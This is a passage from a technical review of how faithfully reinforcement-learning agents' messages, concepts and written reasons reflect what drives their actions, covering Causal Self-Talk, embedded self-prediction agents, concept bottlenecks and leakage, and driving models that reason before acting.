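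*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also points out that an agent can signal without anyone listening. Causal faithfulness requires listening, but the behaviour must also fit the message. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand". *Emergent Language* (2024) uses an even weaker definition, which includes cases where the receiver processes a message and then disregards it. A re-routed agent could meet that definition even if its explanations never affected its actions.

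Lowe and colleagues trained two agents on a simple game. In every round, the computer draws a new table that gives each agent's reward for every pair of actions. Both agents see the whole table, exchange messages and then act at the same time. Each agent's network has shared layers and separate outputs for the action, the message and the value estimate. An agent with an explanation head has the same layout, but its explanation output learns from labels, while the message output here learns from reward.

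The agents appeared to be signaling what they would do next. When the agents had two actions to choose from, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents under other conditions and measured the same quantity.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
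| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| A random message replaces each one before delivery | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The message output receives no training | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for message and action | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second row, no message could have influenced the other agent, yet the messages were as closely related to the sender's actions as before. In the third, messages predicted the action even though the output that produced them had random weights. The shared layers had grouped the game's states by which action the agent would take, and a random readout of those layers preserved some of that grouping. With separate networks, the relation mostly disappeared.

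These results are unusually direct evidence that a shared trunk can make messages and actions agree even when the messages have no use. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that this could happen whenever the two outputs share layers, though they don't claim it happens often.

To test whether the receiver used the messages, the researchers held the state of the game fixed, tried every possible message and measured how much the receiver's action probabilities changed. In 89.3 per cent of the games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of those with eight, the measure was within 2 per cent of its value for no influence. Yet the receivers' weights for the message inputs were about as large as their weights for the payoffs. An engineer therefore can't conclude from substantial weights on the message inputs that an agent acts on the messages.

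The messages had so little effect because they were redundant. Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an agent's action from the other agent's inputs, and removing the message hardly reduced their accuracy. The payoff table already contained nearly everything the message could add. In a re-routed agent, the message is completely redundant because the memory already contains all of its information.

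### Taking the memory away

A message is useful only if its sender has information that the receiver lacks. CST creates this difference within one agent by sending the current message to an earlier version of the agent's memory.

Take the agent at step 400 again. The training program replaces m_400 with m_0, the memory from the start of the episode, before the agent had seen any ducks. It keeps the message that the head computed from m_400 and passes it on with the next observation. The agent can now go straight to the gavagai only if it uses the message. Otherwise it has to search, which means visiting 2.5 rooms on average if it tries them in random order. The message is no longer redundant, because

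P(s | m_0, z_400) ≠ P(s | m_0).

The replacement can come from any earlier step, so a 5,000-step episode has about 12.5 million pairs of a message and an earlier memory. Roy and colleagues used only m_0 in their experiments.

The experiments tested three ways of training the agent to use the message after a replacement. In each one, the head continued to learn from the simulator's labels, which kept the words tied to their ordinary meanings. Without the labels, an agent could learn a private code in which "green" meant the blue room.

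The first variant, CST-RL, uses reward. At each training step, the program has a 3 per cent chance of resetting the memory to m_0, and the agent then has to carry on in the building. CST-RL needs no new loss term, because the ordinary loss L_RL already favours actions that lead to the right duck. Resets come every 33 steps on average, so what the agent learned about the ducks in earlier trials can survive only through its messages. A language message preserves the location of just one duck. This variant also needs additional experience in the environment, because the agent has to act after each reset.

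CST-MR, for memory reconstruction, works on recorded episodes. It adds the loss

L_MR = ||m_{t+1}^{(t←t')} − m_{t+1}||²,

which is the squared distance between the memory that the agent builds after the replacement and the memory it had in the recording. This is a lot to ask of the message. The memory module has 512 units, whereas a one-hot message can take only 256 values, so the agent can't recover everything that it had stored. The loss penalises every missing detail, including details that don't matter for finding ducks.

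CST-PD, for policy distillation, also uses recordings but compares behaviour. Its loss is

L_PD = Σ_{Δt>0} γ(Δt) · D_KL(π_{t+Δt} || π_{t+Δt}^{(t←t')}),

where D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The program runs the recorded observations through the agent with its memory replaced, then compares its action probabilities at later steps with those of the intact agent. The function γ(Δt) sets how much each later step counts. Roy and colleagues counted all steps equally, up to the end of a block that lasted about 33 steps on average.

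The difference between the reward and distillation variants matters if the agent has a habit unrelated to its message. Suppose the intact agent always checks the blue room first, whichever duck it needs. Under CST-PD, the agent should do the same after a reset, so changing its message to "green room" should not affect its first move. The low score would correctly show that the duck's location was not driving that move. CST-RL rewards the agent for going straight to the green room after a reset, even if the intact agent would not. Roy and colleagues therefore think CST-PD aims at faithfulness more directly. They caution that CST-RL's success may depend on a task in which accurate messages and high reward go together.

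### How the messages scored

Roy and colleagues measured correlational faithfulness at every moment when the agent was in the middle room and nobody was interfering. The score was the probability the head assigned to the instructed duck being in the room the agent visited next. If the head assigned 80 per cent to the green room and the agent went there, the score was 0.8, whether or not the duck was there. For language messages, they calculated the probability of each of the four possible sentences and scaled these to add up to 1.

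The studies of odd-one-out agents and STRAT did not make this comparison between text and behaviour. A random message would match the next room one time in four. Even an agent that always went to the room it considered most likely would score below 100 per cent, since it can't be sure that the tags haven't moved.

To test causal faithfulness, the experimenters injected a message at the start of each trial that placed the duck the agent had been told to find in a random room. They then measured how often the agent visited that room next. The message was false about three times in four, so an agent that followed it would usually walk to the wrong duck.

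With one-hot messages, CST agents had about the same correlational faithfulness as agents with ordinary or re-routed decoders. But all three CST variants had substantially higher causal faithfulness than the re-routed decoder, which scored barely above chance. Roy and colleagues averaged these results over five to ten training runs per method and reported them only in charts.

The gains were smaller with language messages. CST-RL improved causal faithfulness the most, and CST-PD improved it moderately. CST-MR either interfered with learning the task or failed to make the messages causally faithful. Roy and colleagues suggest that language did worse because each sentence gives the location of only one duck, while a one-hot message gives the locations of all four. This difference would matter more with the resets in CST-RL, since any location missing from the message is lost.

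The comparison with the re-routed decoder is incomplete because the paper does not state whether those agents' memories were reset to m_0 when a message was injected, as the CST agents' were. If they kept their memories, each false message had to compete with what the agent already remembered, and a low score would be less surprising. If their memories were reset, they were in a situation they had not been trained for. Either way, the test was harder for them than for the CST agents.

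A further experiment tested whether a person could use the messages to help the agent. Roy and colleagues first measured the return when the simulator reshuffled the tags before every trial, which made the agent's memories of earlier trials useless, and then when it never reshuffled them. These two results showed roughly how well the agent did with the least and the most information from memory. Finally, they reshuffled the tags before every trial again, but began each trial by injecting a message with the ducks' correct locations.

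The injected messages reportedly guided CST agents, and worked best with CST-RL. This shows that the agents could turn the messages into useful behaviour, but by itself it is weak evidence that their explanations are faithful. A designer could train an agent to follow hints through a separate input without making the agent's own descriptions faithful.

### What the intact agent uses

Roy and colleagues' causal test shows that a message can steer a CST agent that has just lost its memory, but not that the agent relies on its messages when its memory is intact, as it is in normal operation.

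A bus driver who has forgotten the morning's duty sheet might look at the bus's own destination sign to find out where to go, so changing the sign would change the route. On an ordinary day, the driver remembers the duty sheet and doesn't need the sign.

Two CST agents could differ in the same way. Agent C always goes to the room in its latest message. Agent D goes to the room it remembers and uses the message only when its memory is blank. In the table, the false message places the instructed duck in the blue room, but the agent last saw it in the green room.

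| Test | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| No interference, message names the green room | Green room | Green room |
| False message, memory reset | Blue room | Blue room |
| False message, memory kept | Blue room | Green room |

Roy and colleagues ran tests like those in the first two rows, and such tests can't distinguish between the agents. Only agent C's explanations would be causally faithful in normal operation.

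Either kind of agent is plausible. While a CST agent's memory is intact, the messages it receives are redundant, as they are for a re-routed agent, and the random sampling makes its memory the better guide, which favours agent D. But under CST-RL the agent loses its memory about every 33 steps, and the same network has to act both with and without it. Always using the message might be the simplest thing for the network to learn. CST-RL therefore seems more likely to produce agent C than the other two variants are, since in those the agent never has to act after a reset.

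The test in the third row would settle the question for any given agent, and it requires no further training. A researcher would keep the memory and the observation fixed, try each of the four sentences, and see how much the agent's next moves changed. Lowe and colleagues used this approach with their pairs of agents. They also warn against blanking out a trained agent's messages. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so the agent might do badly even if the messages had contained nothing useful.

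Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they have to reset the memory to intervene effectively on the message, and that this is a limitation of always using m_0. They think the general version of CST, which uses memories from any earlier step, could overcome this. The reshuffling in DaxDucks suggests how it could help. Suppose the agent remembers at step 900 that the dax is in the red room. The tags then move, and by step 1,000 it has found the dax in the blue room. If training combines the message from step 1,000 with the memory from step 900, the two conflict and the message is correct. An agent that often met such conflicts might learn to rely on the message over its memory. It might then also follow a changed message without a memory reset, but Roy and colleagues did not test this.

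### True locations and beliefs

Roy and colleagues describe the messages as expressing the agent's beliefs, but the labels are the ducks' true locations. So if the agent's belief is out of date just after a reshuffle, the text loss penalises a message that reports it accurately. The same would happen with STRAT's inventory line.

Like STRAT's text, the messages at best summarise what can be inferred from the memory, which may differ from how the policy uses it. For example, if the policy mixed up kleegs and plorks, the labels would not train the head to report the mistake. The correlational test could reveal the mistake, because the agent would keep going to rooms that its messages described as unlikely.

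The messages also leave out much of what might affect an action, such as which rooms the agent has already searched in the current trial and which way it is facing. Because the experiments reset the memory completely, the message has to contain everything the agent still needs from its past. Roy and colleagues consider this unrealistic in more complex environments, where an agent would have to combine a partial message with the rest of its memory. They note that a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also need to include the agent's goals and plans, which DaxDucks messages don't describe. They also leave open how well the method would work with fewer labels or in situations the labels never covered.

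### Later work on agents that use their own words

There seems to be no direct follow-up to Causal Self-Talk, but several later methods also feed an agent's own language back to it. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024), agents write general rules about how to act and then learn from them. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) trains a policy to imitate demonstrations using short generated descriptions of behaviour. The generator's loss is separate from the policy's, so the descriptions can guide the policy without being reports of its computations.

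*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) is closer to the re-routed decoder. A language model first writes an assessment z_t of how the task is going, then chooses an action:

z_t ~ π(· | h_{t−1}, o_t), and a_t ~ π(· | h_{t−1}, o_t, z_t),

where h_{t−1} is the history so far and o_t is the new observation. The history remains available when the model chooses its action, so the assessment adds no new information about the world. But writing can still help a language model, because the text may contain the result of a calculation that the model would otherwise have to do while choosing the action. Redundancy is therefore a weaker reason to expect such a model to ignore its own words. Whether it acts on a particular assessment still has to be tested by changing the assessment.

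*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tries to make a language model's explanations report more accurately what affected its decisions. The explanation doesn't need to influence the decision, whereas CST tries to make it do so. The method inserts a change Δ into the model's input and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions Δ. Training rewards the model for mentioning Δ if it affected the decision and for leaving it out if it didn't.

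The same idea could let an explanation head learn from the agent's behaviour as well as from the simulator's labels. In DaxDucks, a researcher could repaint a room and check whether the agent's route changed. The head would then earn a reward for mentioning the paint only if the repainting had changed the route. Its messages would need words for wall colour as a reason, but DaxDucks messages can only describe where a duck is.

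## Policies computed from readable concepts or predictions

A Causal Self-Talk agent may ignore its own message whenever its memory is intact, because the policy head still takes that memory as input. Designers can prevent this by computing the action only from a readable quantity, such as a concept or prediction. Changing the quantity can then change the action, and the agent needs no special training to use it. But the quantity must also mean what its name suggests, which is harder to guarantee.

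### Choosing between predicted futures

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built agents that choose actions by comparing named predictions. For each available action, one network predicts quantities the designer picked, such as how much damage a base will suffer. A second network, the combining function C, combines each action's predictions into a single score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Lin et al. call this an embedded self-prediction (ESP) model because the agent predicts the results of its own future behaviour.

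For each quantity, the designer supplies a feature f_i that the simulator can measure at every step. The prediction for action a in state s is

Q_i(s, a) = E[f_i(t) + γ·f_i(t+1) + γ²·f_i(t+2) + …],

which is the expected discounted sum of the feature if the agent takes action a now and then follows its usual policy. It has the same form as a value estimate, with the feature in place of the reward. The value of the action is

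Q(s, a) = C(Q_1(s, a), …, Q_n(s, a)).

The observation can affect the choice only through the n predictions.

Suppose the rock-collecting rover works this way and makes two predictions. Its combining function has learned to multiply them, because rocks count only if the rover brings them back to base.

| Prediction | Stay out | Go home |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks collected | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of getting back to base | 0.5 | 0.9 |
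| Value of the action | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The rover goes home. If someone raises the predicted chance of getting back after staying out from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of staying out becomes 4.8 and the rover stays out.

To explain a preference, Lin and colleagues calculate how much each prediction contributed to it. They move in a straight line from the rejected action's predictions, x_b, to the chosen action's predictions, x_a, and average the slope of C along the way. This gives each prediction a weight,

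w_i = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂x_i (x_b + α(x_a − x_b)) dα,

and the weighted differences add up to the difference in value:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ w_i · [Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, b)].

For the rover, the weight on rocks is the average chance of getting back, 0.7, and the weight on that chance is the average number of rocks, 5. So

3.6 − 3.0 = 0.7 × (4 − 6) + 5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −1.4 + 2.0.

The rover goes home because its better chance of getting back outweighs the lost rocks. When there are many predictions, Lin and colleagues show only the smallest set of favourable contributions that outweighs all the unfavourable ones.

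They call an explanation sound if its contributions add up in this way, which is a fairly weak requirement because other weights can give the same total. With weights of 0.9 and 6, the rover's contributions would be −1.8 and 2.4, which also sum to 0.6. The agent does compute the predictions and the action's value, but exactly how much of that value is attributed to each prediction depends on the attribution method.

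### How the ESP agents performed

The two networks learn from different signals. After each step, the prediction for feature i moves towards

f_i + γ·Q_i(s', a'),

where s' is the next state and a' is the action the agent currently prefers there. The combining function's output moves towards r + δ·Q(s', a'), where r is the reward and δ is its discount factor. The second update leaves the prediction network alone. Reward therefore can't turn the prediction of base damage into a signal for something else, as it could if both losses trained the same layers.

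Lin and colleagues tested the design on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Averaged over ten training runs, the ESP agents' final performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of agents trained with DQN, a common algorithm that learns action values.

The harder test was Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. Two players buy military units and send them along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. One ESP agent used 17 predictions. Twelve covered the damage each of three unit types would do to each of four bases, and five covered how the game would end. The agent eventually won nearly 100 per cent of its games against the opponent it trained with.

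An ordinary agent with the same architecture, including the 17-number layer, consistently failed to learn the game when that layer was not trained to predict anything. With a 131-number layer it did learn, though more slowly than the ESP agents. A narrow layer can therefore seriously hinder learning from reward alone, and in this game, training the layer on well-chosen predictions removed that obstacle.

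The predictions were also fairly accurate. Lin and colleagues compared them with simulations run from many states under the agent's policy, and the errors were small by the end of training. In one state, the agent predicted that enemy units called Immortals would do 80 per cent damage to its top base if it sent its own units to the bottom lane and almost none if it sent them to the top lane, and it chose the top.

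In another game, against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane but bought almost nothing to defend that lane. The explanation attributed this choice to the damage the agent expected to do later in the top lane. The agent lost, probably because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack. Its forecast was too optimistic, but the explanation correctly identified the forecast as the reason for the purchase. The wall-following agent's sentence about the key, by contrast, was true but did not identify what drove its actions.

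### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck does the same with descriptions of the present. One network, g, turns the state into named concepts, such as "the door is open", and another, f, turns the concepts into an action:

π(s) = f(g(s)).

The usual training loss, as *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) describes it, has the same form as the loss for an explanation head, with concept labels in place of text. The difference is that f takes the labelled outputs as its only input.

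Labelling the concepts takes a lot of work. An earlier method that trained both networks together used between 1 million and 15 million labels, one for every state the agent met, while LICORICE needed 300 to 5,000, depending on the game. LICORICE alternates between training g on a small labelled set and freezing g while f learns from reward. It also uses its labels on states where several copies of the concept network disagree, and skips many of the near-identical frames that an agent sees in a row.

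With accurate labels, LICORICE reached almost 100 per cent of the maximum reward in all five of its environments. Ye and colleagues defined that maximum as the reward of an agent trained on the true concepts, so the result mostly shows that a few labels can replace millions. It doesn't measure how much reward an agent loses by acting on concepts. But in CartPole and Pong, the maximum is also the highest possible score, so the concept bottleneck didn't lower the achievable reward there.

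They also tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, as the label source. With its labels, the agents reached 83 and 88 per cent of the maximum in two simple grid worlds but less than 25 per cent in the other three environments. Newer models would probably label better, but when a bottleneck is trained on wrong labels, mistakes in its concepts lead directly to mistakes in the actions, a problem that an explanation head avoids.

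The same dependence lets a person correct the agent while it is running. Ye and colleagues randomly changed a fifth of the concept values in three environments, which sharply reduced reward. Reward recovered as they replaced more of the corrupted values with the true ones. In two examples from a game with a locked door, changing only the concept for whether the door was open changed the agent's next action.

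Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the second stage readable too. Their agents, SCoBots, start from a list of objects and their positions, calculate relations such as distance and speed, and use those relations to choose an action. The researchers first train a small neural network to make the choice, then convert it into a decision tree. In a skiing game, one branch of the tree turns the skier right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

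The tree for Pong showed that the agent positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. The scores of ordinary agents also fell to that level, although maps of the pixels that mattered to them had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

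Removing the opponent from the list of objects fixed the problem, and SCoBots could then play with or without a visible opponent. Unlike changing a concept's value during a game, this correction restricts what the policy can learn to use. It is possible only because the policy has no other source of information about the opponent.

SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary agents on nine Atari games and slightly better on five. The comparison favours them, though, because they received almost perfect object positions from the game's memory while the ordinary agents worked from images. The researchers also removed concepts they considered unimportant and added helpful reward signals in some games. When they added detection errors to a neural version of the agents, only the scores in Kangaroo fell noticeably.

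### Explanations from attention

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes HEX-RL, an agent that plays text adventures. The agent uses readable facts to choose its actions, but other information can also influence the choice without passing through those facts. As it explores, it answers questions such as "What am I carrying?" and stores the answers as a graph of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. An attention mechanism weights the facts, and a template turns the most heavily weighted ones into sentences. When the agent takes a jewelled egg from a nest, for example, the explanation is "egg is interactable".

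The weights do take part in choosing the action. The policy receives

v = q + Σ α_i · g_i,

where g_i represents one part of the graph and α_i is the attention on it. But q already contains a summary of the whole graph and of the game's text, so the action can depend on a fact that gets little attention. A large weight doesn't guarantee much influence either. If the policy's later layers ignore the numbers that represent the egg, the agent will act the same whether the weight on them is 0.8 or 0.1.

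HEX-RL's scores were close to those of the best comparable agents. It averaged 28.2 per cent of the available points over nine games, while the strongest of those agents averaged 30.8 per cent. HEX-RL's average for the best score reached in each game was slightly higher.

Peng and colleagues recruited 40 people, most of them unfamiliar with the games, to compare explanations. Each person read ten pairs, with one explanation from HEX-RL and one built from the words of the game's text that received the most attention. For each pair, they picked the explanation that gave them more confidence in the agent's choice, the one that seemed more human and the one that better helped them understand the choice. Participants preferred HEX-RL's explanations on all three questions by a statistically significant margin.

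These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. An explanation that makes people more confident in a bad choice would score well on the first question. The answers to the three questions were also strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.67 to 0.89, so they may largely reflect one general impression. Researchers could test faithfulness by deleting the fact about the egg from the graph and checking whether the agent still took the egg.

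HEX-RL also produces longer explanations that relate an action to a later goal, but these are less closely tied to how the agent computes its actions. A separate program looks for steps that often occur together in saved games, then filters them with a language model trained on transcripts of human play. The filter favours steps a human player would probably take, which may well make the explanation more convincing without making it more accurate about the agent. Raters found these explanations significantly better at conveying the agent's goal.

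Ji, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Explain*, avoid HEX-RL's extra input q. Their agent divides the screen into patches and matches each patch to concepts such as "dinosaur". Averaging over patches gives each concept c a weight γ_c, and the score of action i is a plain sum,

score_i = Σ γ_c · β_{c,i},

where β_{c,i} is a learned number for how strongly concept c favours that action. After training, those numbers are fixed, so the weights alone determine the action. In five of six Atari games, the agent scored higher than a standard one, with a small deficit in Pong, though each result comes from only five test episodes.

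The labels come from a network trained on people's annotations of what a player should look at. Training pushes the agent to attend to the same things, but it also adjusts the weights to increase reward. A small difference in the weight on "dinosaur", such as 0.31 rather than 0.34, could therefore encode information unrelated to dinosaurs.

### Leakage

Researchers call it leakage when a concept layer's values carry information beyond the concepts' stated meanings and the policy uses that information. Leakage mostly affects soft concepts, whose values can be anything between 0 and 1, because the decimals leave plenty of room for extra information.

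Suppose the rover has a single concept, "the battery is low", and the best policy is to go home only if the battery is low and it is dark. Training on reward can lead g to output 0.95 when the battery is low in daylight and 0.99 when it is low at night, and lead f to send the rover home when the output is above 0.97. Outputting 0.95 instead of 0.99 adds only about 0.04 to the concept loss. An engineer sees "low" with high confidence in both cases and can't tell that the decision depended on darkness.

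This rover would pass a simple causal test. Setting the concept to 0 makes the rover stay out, and setting it to 1 sends the rover home, as the concept's name suggests. The test changes the action through the readable layer but does not detect the distinction the agent uses in normal operation.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their classifiers had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and a classifier that used the correct values could only guess. But a classifier that used the soft values was right 69 per cent of the time.

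The values leaked because the probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it looks like a 4, and the classifier learned to use the differences between digits. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept network first, without reference to odd and even numbers, so leakage doesn't require reward or task pressure. Separate training in ESP and LICORICE keeps reward from reshaping the readable values, but the second network may still exploit accidental patterns that the first one leaves in them.

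Joint training can make leakage much worse. In another experiment, three independent numbers were each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the task was to detect whether at least two were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the network concepts for only two of the numbers. Half the time, one of these is positive and the other negative, so the answer depends on the third number, which the true concepts give no information about. A network given the true concepts had a 0.875 probability of ranking a random case with at least two positive numbers above a random case with fewer. For the jointly trained network the probability was 0.999, so its two concepts also carried information about the third number.

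A high concept accuracy therefore isn't enough, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also points out. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the output to be predicted, ĉ the soft concept values, c the hard yes-or-no values, and H the remaining uncertainty about y. It measures how much the decimals still help once the yes or no is known. For the rover, one would use the action as y. If low batteries occur equally often by day and by night, the action is uncertain by one bit given only "low", and the soft value removes that uncertainty completely.

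### Attempts to stop it

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the policy receives it. The rover's 0.95 and 0.99 would both become 1, so the policy could no longer use them to tell day from night. The rover could still signal daylight by outputting "not low", but that would show up as an error against the labels.

Rounding concept values has drawbacks. In image-classification tests, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that models with hard concepts started well below the paper's own models and improved much more slowly when a person corrected only a few concepts. The paper's own models keep soft values but add a penalty for retaining unneeded information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains the aim of such penalties. A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything about its concept and minimal if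 it keeps nothing else. The usual concept loss directly rewards only sufficiency.

Hard values do not stop every leak either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, could together carry a surprising amount of information about the digits. Information also leaked when they gave the network an extra unlabelled unit for missing information, and when they removed correlations between concepts.

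*Prism* (2026) applies discrete concepts to reinforcement learning, with an agent that plays the board game Go and assigns each position to a numbered concept. Adding this bottleneck didn't measurably reduce the agent's performance. The agent won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program, but it won only 51.8 per cent when random legal moves replaced its moves for concept 16, which covered 15.4 per cent of positions. Randomising the moves for nearly all the other concepts had little effect. A concept's number doesn't explain the agent's moves, so someone still has to work out what the positions in concept 16 have in common.

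Another way to look for leakage is to set the concepts by hand. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares the second network from the finished model with a fresh one trained on the true concepts from the start, testing both on the true concepts. If the fresh network is right 90 per cent of the time and the original only 70 per cent, the original had been relying on something other than the concepts' meanings. The paper treats poor performance after the concepts are set by hand as proof of leakage, but good performance doesn't rule it out.

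Setting the concept to exactly 0 or 1 would not expose the leaking rover's problem, because the rover behaves sensibly at either setting. A better test would change the value from 0.95 to 0.99 and back. Both values mean "the battery is low", so any change in the action shows that the policy is using the decimals.

Leakage matters most when inputs differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that human corrections to concepts often fail to improve a model's accuracy as they should on such inputs. Their own model still allows leakage, but it learns to use the leaked information on familiar inputs and ignore it on unfamiliar ones, which improved accuracy on both. The drawback is that the concepts still don't account for the model's decisions on familiar inputs.

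SCoBots avoid the training problem because fixed functions calculate their concepts, so reward can't alter them. The opponent's paddle did carry information about the ball, but that information came from the game itself, and the decision tree showed that the agent was using it.

### What a forced bottleneck costs

An explanation head can't make an agent worse at run time, because the policy can still use everything in the trunk, whereas a bottleneck discards whatever its concepts don't express. This is probably the main reason developers prefer auxiliary heads. These heads can also improve learning, as they did for the odd-one-out agents.

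Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a limit on the loss. Two states that have the same concept values look identical to the policy. Let ε be the largest difference in the value of any one action between two such states. Then the best policy that uses the concepts loses at most

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where V* is the value of the best possible policy and V_c that of the concept policy. If the concepts separate all states in which the actions have different values, ε is zero and nothing is lost. For a rover with one honest concept for its battery, ε is large, because going home has very different values by day and by night.

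The limit is often too loose to be useful in practice. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it allows a loss of 20, but no policy can earn more than 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. It is mainly useful for choosing concepts. Raman and colleagues' algorithm picks the set that best separates states whose action values differ, and the sets it picked matched or outperformed those chosen by hand.

ESP, SCoBots and LICORICE got their good results on tasks whose important quantities are easy to name, such as base damage or the position of a ball. Delfosse and colleagues note that their object lists don't cover mazes, where an agent has to represent possible routes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that most work on concept bottlenecks assumes concepts that are easy to perceive and define. If a good decision depends on hundreds of weak cues,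 a short list of concepts will either lower performance or encourage leakage, and a long list may be no easier to understand than the trunk.

Designers can compromise by adding a side channel that carries unlabelled information to the policy, as an earlier multi-agent design did. Delfosse and colleagues left it out of SCoBots to keep the decisions understandable. With a side channel, changing a concept may not change the action, because the policy can get the same information through the side channel. Researchers then have to measure how much the action depends on the concepts, as they do for a robot that writes a reason before acting but still receives the camera image.

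## Driving and robot policies that state their reasons

Researchers trained self-driving systems to give written reasons for their actions before language models could drive. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained one network to control a car and another to explain its actions in sentences such as "The car slows down because the light is red". The controller learned to imitate human drivers by predicting their acceleration and changes of course from video. People who watched the videos wrote the training sentences, so the labels give an onlooker's explanation of why a human driver acted.

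The controller uses attention. It gives each region i of the image a weight α_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes its commands from the weighted regions. The explanation generator has its own weights, β_i. Kim and colleagues tied the two networks together through these weights. In one version the generator reused the controller's weights. In another, training penalised the difference between the two sets,

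D_KL(α || β) = Σ α_i · log(α_i / β_i).

Alignment gives some assurance about what a sentence is based on. If the controller puts most of its weight on a traffic light, the generator incurs a large penalty for basing its sentence mainly on a pedestrian across the road. Without alignment, the generator could explain the braking by anything in the scene that usually goes with braking.

Even when the controller and the explanation generator attend to exactly the same image regions, they can use different information from them. The patch around a traffic light may also contain the brake lights of the car in front, and the controller may have learned to slow down for those while the generator describes the red light. As with HEX-RL's facts, a large attention weight doesn't guarantee much influence on the action. The controller also never receives the generated sentence, so changing the sentence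 would not affect the driving.

### Reasons written before the action

Many newer policies write first and act afterwards. They are vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that take camera images and text and produce movements. Given an observation o, the model writes its reasoning z and then chooses an action a:

π(z, a | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | o, z).

The text is now on the action pathway, so changing it can change the action. But o also appears in the last term, so the action can depend on o directly. A car whose camera shows a red light can write "Stop for the red light" and then stop because of the camera image alone. Training may put little pressure on the model to use the sentence, just as it put little pressure on a re-routed agent to use a message that repeated its own memory. To find out how much a model relies on its text, researchers have to hold o fixed, replace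 z and measure how much a changes.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) study driving models that state their reasons. *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that controls a robot arm. These models learn mainly by imitation, and some then learn from reward.

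| System | What it imitates | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' controller | Human drivers' commands | None |
| Song and colleagues' driving agents | Human drivers' paths | In three versions, with reward for matching the driver's position and speed |
| Foutter and colleagues' planner | Expert drivers' paths | Reward for matching the driver's path and for consistent reasoning |
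| DeepThinkVLA | Robot demonstrations | Reward for completing the task |

In the two driving projects, even the reinforcement stage mostly rewards the agent for matching a recorded driver. Only DeepThinkVLA's reward depends on what the agent achieves in its environment.

### Driving with and without reasons

To measure reliance on the text, Song and colleagues built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 driving situations of 61 types, taken from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving logs. An agent trained on DriveMind receives camera images and a short text that gives the car's current state, its recent path and where it is heading. It learns to write reasoning and then the path the human driver took. The researchers kept these parts separate so that they could remove any of them and retrain the agent.

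GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning from a prompt that contained an accurate description of the scene and the path the driver went on to take. Its task was to explain the logic behind that path. Human experts checked about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back only two, so the reasons are evidently sensible. But GPT-4.1 already knew what the driver had done when it wrote them, so they needn't match what the driver responded to, let alone what an agent trained on them responds to.

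The table shows scores for agents built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model when they planned three seconds ahead. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, a simulator carries out the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| What the agent used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text inputs and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
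| Images and text inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Text inputs only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, text inputs without the recent path | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasoning, no text inputs | 54.56 | 79.19 |

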